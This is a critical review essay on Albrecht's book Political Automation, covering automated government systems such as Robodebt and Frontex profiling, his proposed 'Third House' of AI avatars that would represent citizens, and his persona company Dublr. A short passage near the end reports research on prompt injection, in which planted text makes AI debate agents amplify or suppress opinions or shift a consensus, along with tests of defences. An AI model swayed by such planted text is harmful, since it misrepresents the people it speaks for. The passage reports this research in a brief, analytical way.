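Albrecht gives his fullest account of AI in government in *Political Automation*, which Oxford University Press published in spring 2025, shortly before his paper on the refugee personas. "AI governance" usually means the rules that governments make for companies such as Meta and Microsoft. Albrecht told Wang (2025) in *AI in Government*, a Q&A for Columbia SIPA, that he instead studies how governments themselves use AI to govern.

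Albrecht told John Cabot University that he did fieldwork in several regions and interviewed civil rights activists who were confronting these systems. Five of the book's chapters are named after places: California, Europe, Africa, India and Kenya. They alternate with four chapters on kinds of data, and in the last chapter he proposes reforms. Oxford University Press's description lists policing, national security and peacekeeping among the book's subjects. In a summer 2026 interview on the Ralph Bunche Institute's podcast *Beyond Free Speech*, Albrecht said the book covers every level of government from local authorities to the UN.

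Activists are a good source on how these systems harm people, but they are less likely to know how often the systems work as intended. The chapters on places are also short, at 10 to 17 pages each. The book is therefore probably closer to a comparative survey than to traditional ethnography. The proposal takes up 17 pages, and two lists of further reading take up about 65.

### Political machines and the data they use

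Albrecht uses the term "political machine" for an AI system that supports or automates government decisions. He describes these systems as mundane, even "a little boring". Separate offices adopt them to solve small problems, and over time software takes over more of officials' work.

He gives several examples in *Political Machines* (2025), an article in The Global Observatory that he wrote to accompany the book. The best known is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that calculated welfare overpayments and demanded repayment. It sent thousands of people false debt notices and ran for years before legal challenges exposed its flaws. The government agreed to a settlement of A$1.8 billion.

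Robodebt was hardly AI, though. Its main error was to spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, which produced false debts for people who had worked only part of it. A clerk could have made the same mistake by hand, but not on the same scale.

Another example is Frontex, the EU's border agency, which Albrecht says uses automated profiling to decide which travellers get extra checks. In one respect this is harder to challenge than Robodebt, because people who get a false debt notice know about it and can go to court, while a traveller may never find out that software selected them.

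Political machines depend on data about citizens, which Albrecht divides into four layers:

| Layer | Examples | Chapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Body | Vital signs, facial geometry, gait | The Informatized Body |
| Thoughts and emotions | Sentiment analysis, personality profiles | Mechanics of Expression |
| Relations | Contacts and interactions | Digitized Biographies |
| Environment | Climate, economic and political indicators | The Eye of Nations |

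He argues that the layers together make up a digital version of each citizen, and that the state increasingly deals with this version instead of the person. A "driverless government," he says, needs data about the people it governs, just as a driverless car needs sensors to detect trees and bicycles.

The layers differ a lot in reliability, because a camera can measure someone's face directly but software can only infer their mood or political values. Albrecht knows this kind of inference well from his own forecasting projects, which relied on sentiment analysis.

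### The argument for a Third House

As a remedy, Albrecht proposes the Third House, a virtual chamber that would make rules only for AI in government. Its members would be "digital citizens", AI replicas that each speak for one person. He compares them to avatars in the online games Roblox and Second Life. People would tell their avatars what they think is good or bad, and the avatars would negotiate with millions of others.

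The case for it has three premises:

1. Government AI is too fast and too scattered for elected representatives to follow.
2. Rules alone can't stop it from steering people's behaviour.
3. Citizens therefore need AI of their own to represent them.

César Hidalgo had proposed a similar idea, "augmented democracy", in 2018. His software agents would help people take part in many more political decisions. Albrecht's version is narrower because its agents would only make rules about government AI.

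He is less consistent about what would happen to existing parliaments. In 2025 he described the Third House as an extra layer on top of them, though he thought they might become ceremonial over hundreds of years, like many monarchies. In 2026 he told the Ralph Bunche Institute that the human representative "will eventually be out of a job".

It is also unclear whether the Third House would be direct democracy, as the publisher calls it, because a software avatar would represent each citizen in negotiations.

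### Speed and scale

Albrecht is right that elected politicians can't keep track of every AI system. A member of Congress may have no idea how a local police force uses AI. But the problem is mostly missing information, which governments can collect without a new chamber. His own article mentions a Finnish register of government AI systems and Canada's method for assessing systems before they go into use.

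New York State is trying something similar. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, Albrecht's former UNU-CPR colleague, is now the state's chief AI officer and moderated the April 2026 panel at Carnegie Council. She said she was introducing a generative AI tool across 51 agencies with 130,000 people. State policy forbids agencies from letting AI make decisions without human oversight. She planned to have every agency report its checks to a central dashboard, which she called "a lot of work".

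The argument from speed is weaker. Tax offices issue millions of assessments a year, and parliaments don't review each one. They pass the tax laws, and auditors and courts deal with the mistakes. Robodebt did so much damage because it took years to stop, so faster appeals and audits would have helped more than faster legislation.

Slowness can also be useful. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025), officials who object and judges who block orders protect the public from hasty or tyrannical decisions. This supports Albrecht's worry about replacing officials with software, which is less likely to object. But it counts against his remedy, because a chamber that works at machine speed would not restore the delay.

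### Rules and nudging

Albrecht compares AI's influence on behaviour to an avalanche, which no fence can stop. He supports regulation but thinks AI will always nudge people one way or another, so citizens should have a say in the direction.

Political machines do more than nudge people. Robodebt demanded money, and Frontex's software selects people for checks. Rules can deal with decisions like these by requiring evidence, giving people a right of appeal or banning a practice altogether. Some rules are weak, which is a reason to write stronger ones. New Zealand's Algorithm Charter, for instance, is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism.

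The Third House would also have to rely on rules. If a police force can ignore a parliament's limits on its software, it can ignore a virtual chamber's limits too, unless courts and inspectors enforce them. Albrecht doesn't explain why rules from digital citizens would work better.

Eli Karetny raised the same problem when he interviewed Albrecht for the Ralph Bunche Institute. He asked how to stop someone from secretly adjusting people's digital representatives, as social media companies adjust their feeds. Albrecht called regulation, including audits and transparency requirements, the "first kind of line of defense." So the Third House would itself depend on the kind of rules he considers insufficient for government AI.

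### Digital citizens as representatives

Albrecht told Wang that "we cannot have humans control something that is not human". If that were true, people couldn't control their digital citizens either, and the Third House would fail for the same reason as parliament. The more defensible claim is that people need AI tools to keep up with AI systems. But auditors, journalists and elected representatives could use such tools without an AI replica of every voter.

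The best evidence that replicas could work comes from Brazil. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) used data from volunteers who had compared pairs of policies during the 2022 presidential election. The 67 policies came from the programmes of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. Gudiño-Rosero trained six language models on some of the volunteers' choices and tested whether the models could predict others.

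The models did better than a simple rule under which left-wing voters always choose Lula's policies and right-wing voters always choose Bolsonaro's. This rule is easy to beat, since few people agree with everything in one candidate's programme. But the models were old or small by 2026 standards, so newer ones might do better.

Predicting which of two familiar policies someone would choose is also much easier than negotiating for them. Many people have no settled view on, say, how a benefits office should weigh different kinds of data, so a digital citizen would have to invent one for them.

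Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, studied what happens when AI agents speak for people. Habermolt is a public website where agents debate on behalf of their users. It is almost certainly the experiment that Albrecht called "Habermoot" in his 2026 interview. An agent learns about its user through an interview, and can then join debates on its own or first interview the user again about the topic.

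Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike than those they wrote after a topic interview, with average similarities of 0.745 and 0.649 on a measure where identical texts score 1. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer profiles of their users didn't write more distinctive opinions.

The comparison uses only 33 opinions from topic interviews, and similar opinions aren't necessarily wrong. But the result suggests that the agents' opinions came partly from the language model instead of the user. This is a serious problem for the Third House, because nobody could interview millions of citizens about every question, and the method that would work on that scale made people sound alike.

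Digital citizens would also be vulnerable to manipulation. In another part of the thesis, Gudiño-Rosero examined "prompt injection", in which someone plants text that changes how a language model behaves. In an AI-run debate, such text can amplify some opinions, suppress others or shift the consensus. Gudiño-Rosero also tested defences, but a chamber with real power would attract more determined attackers than an experiment does.

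### Reception

No scholarly review of the book seems to have appeared by December 2026. The publisher provides enthusiastic endorsements, which are chosen to help sell the book. In one, Jean-Marie Guéhenno, a professor at Columbia SIPA, where Albrecht also teaches, calls him "one of the first thinkers to offer a practical response" to technology's redistribution of power.

Most of the public discussion has been in interviews, where Albrecht could explain his ideas but was rarely challenged on them. Three of the interviewers belong to institutions where he studied or teaches: John Cabot, Columbia and CUNY. The Age of AI podcast's *AI and the Future of Citizenship* is an exception.

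### From calculator to algocracy

Albrecht used to sound much less worried about AI. When John Cabot University asked him around 2019 whether AI had a negative side, he said no. He called it "just a very large calculator" and said his research had found nothing particularly dangerous. He did see major problems with privacy and with the question of whether companies or states should control people's data.

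By 2025 he was warning of "algocracy", or rule by algorithms. He feared a new class divide between people who can direct AI and people who are only subject to its decisions. He told Wang that the most urgent risk was that people would become mentally lazy and leave moral judgments to machines.

When John Cabot University asked Albrecht what had changed, he answered that he held "the same fundamentally optimistic view" as in 2019. He said AI was still a tool that people program, and the real change was how much data governments now had about their citizens.

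This is only partly convincing. Albrecht has consistently worried more about who controls the data than about AI itself, and he still expects a good outcome if people build the right institutions. But his view of the technology has changed. Someone who sees nothing particularly dangerous in AI doesn't usually propose a new branch of government to contain it. By 2026 he was also describing digital citizens as "in a sense alive", with a different form of intelligence from ours, which would not describe a calculator.

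### Dublr

Albrecht is now trying to build part of the Third House through his company, Dublr. He told the Ralph Bunche Institute that the company is working on the "first iteration" of the infrastructure. In April 2026, he said at Carnegie Council that Dublr "has just started".

Dublr makes synthetic samples, sets of AI personas meant to represent a real population. It builds them from academic research, demographic data, polls and other sources. Albrecht wants community organisers, nonprofits, aid agencies and local and state governments to use them when making decisions. He says the company is also developing ways for representatives of real communities to help calibrate the samples.

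Dublr's synthetic samples differ from the digital citizens proposed in the book in two ways. A digital citizen would represent one person, who could correct it, whereas a synthetic sample represents a group. Digital citizens would also work for the people they represent, while Dublr's intended users are mostly institutions that make decisions about people. The product's democratic character would come from its link to real communities, which is the part Albrecht describes in least detail.

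There seems to be no independent reporting on Dublr, and Albrecht hasn't named any customers. He says the company has a method for checking that its samples are accurate, but he doesn't describe the method or say how accurate the samples are. His test of Amina was too small to establish their accuracy. UNHCR, an obvious potential customer, calls it "an open question" how well AI can fill gaps in data about hard-to-reach people in humanitarian settings.

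Albrecht now has a commercial interest in the idea. When he says that governments will inevitably use synthetic samples and should connect them to citizens, he is also describing the market for his product. He was open about this in both of his 2026 appearances. This interest probably doesn't explain why he first proposed the Third House, since the book came out about a year before he described the company as just starting.

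### Three dangers and two rights

Albrecht names three dangers in the technology. The one he presents as most serious is that governments could mistake a prediction for consent. An official might tell people there was no need to ask them about a policy because their synthetic sample had agreed to it. Albrecht calls this "tyrannical" and insists that authority can come only from real people.

He also fears that personas could drift from the people they represent as they debate one another, and that people might stop thinking about politics once software does it for them.

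This last danger is hard to separate from his proposal. He told Wang that machines "can, should, and will" take over the mental work of politics, and compared this to using a tractor instead of ploughing by hand. He hopes people will use the time they save for better conversations about their values. But much of the mental work of politics is deciding what one values when two good things conflict, and a digital citizen would make those decisions.

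He argues that citizens need two new rights. The first is access to their own data, under a kind of personal freedom of information law. He imagines a few simple charts, perhaps in an app, that show people what the government knows about them.

The other is freedom of thought, by which he means people's right to reject the thoughts that software attributes to them. He sees this as an extension of free speech. Free speech protects people when governments respond to what they say, but it helps less when software infers what they think and officials act on the inference. He expects the problem to get worse as sensors move closer to the body, and eventually into the brain.

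This is the most original part of his argument, and it creates a difficulty for Dublr, because a synthetic sample also attributes thoughts to people who haven't spoken. Someone with a personal digital citizen could say that it had misrepresented them and correct it. Objecting to a sample of a whole neighbourhood is much harder, because no single persona in it is meant to represent any particular resident.

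### The debate with Alexis Crews

Alexis Crews was "not quite sold" on the idea at the Carnegie Council panel. One of her objections was about languages, which Albrecht only partly answered by pointing to AI translation.

Her other objection was about consent. She asked whether citizens wanted the government to use their data in this way, and whether they would have to opt in. Albrecht answered that governments already had too much data and that his system wouldn't give them more. It would only let people see the data and influence how officials used it.

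That is hard to reconcile with another idea he described the same evening. A whole community would train a language model by telling it their political views, such as support for gun rights or for Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and the model could then make quick decisions on the community's behalf. This would create a new and very sensitive record of people's politics, which someone would have to keep. He also didn't answer the question about opting in.

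Crews mentioned a different approach, in which people spoke for themselves and AI helped to collect or summarise what they said. In Chile, she said, more than 500 people had recently used AI tools to share their views on pensions and healthcare, and Taiwan had gathered comments from thousands of people on planned regulations.

Albrecht says he is writing a second book, which will review experiments with AI and democracy and look for trends among them. His company now competes in that field.
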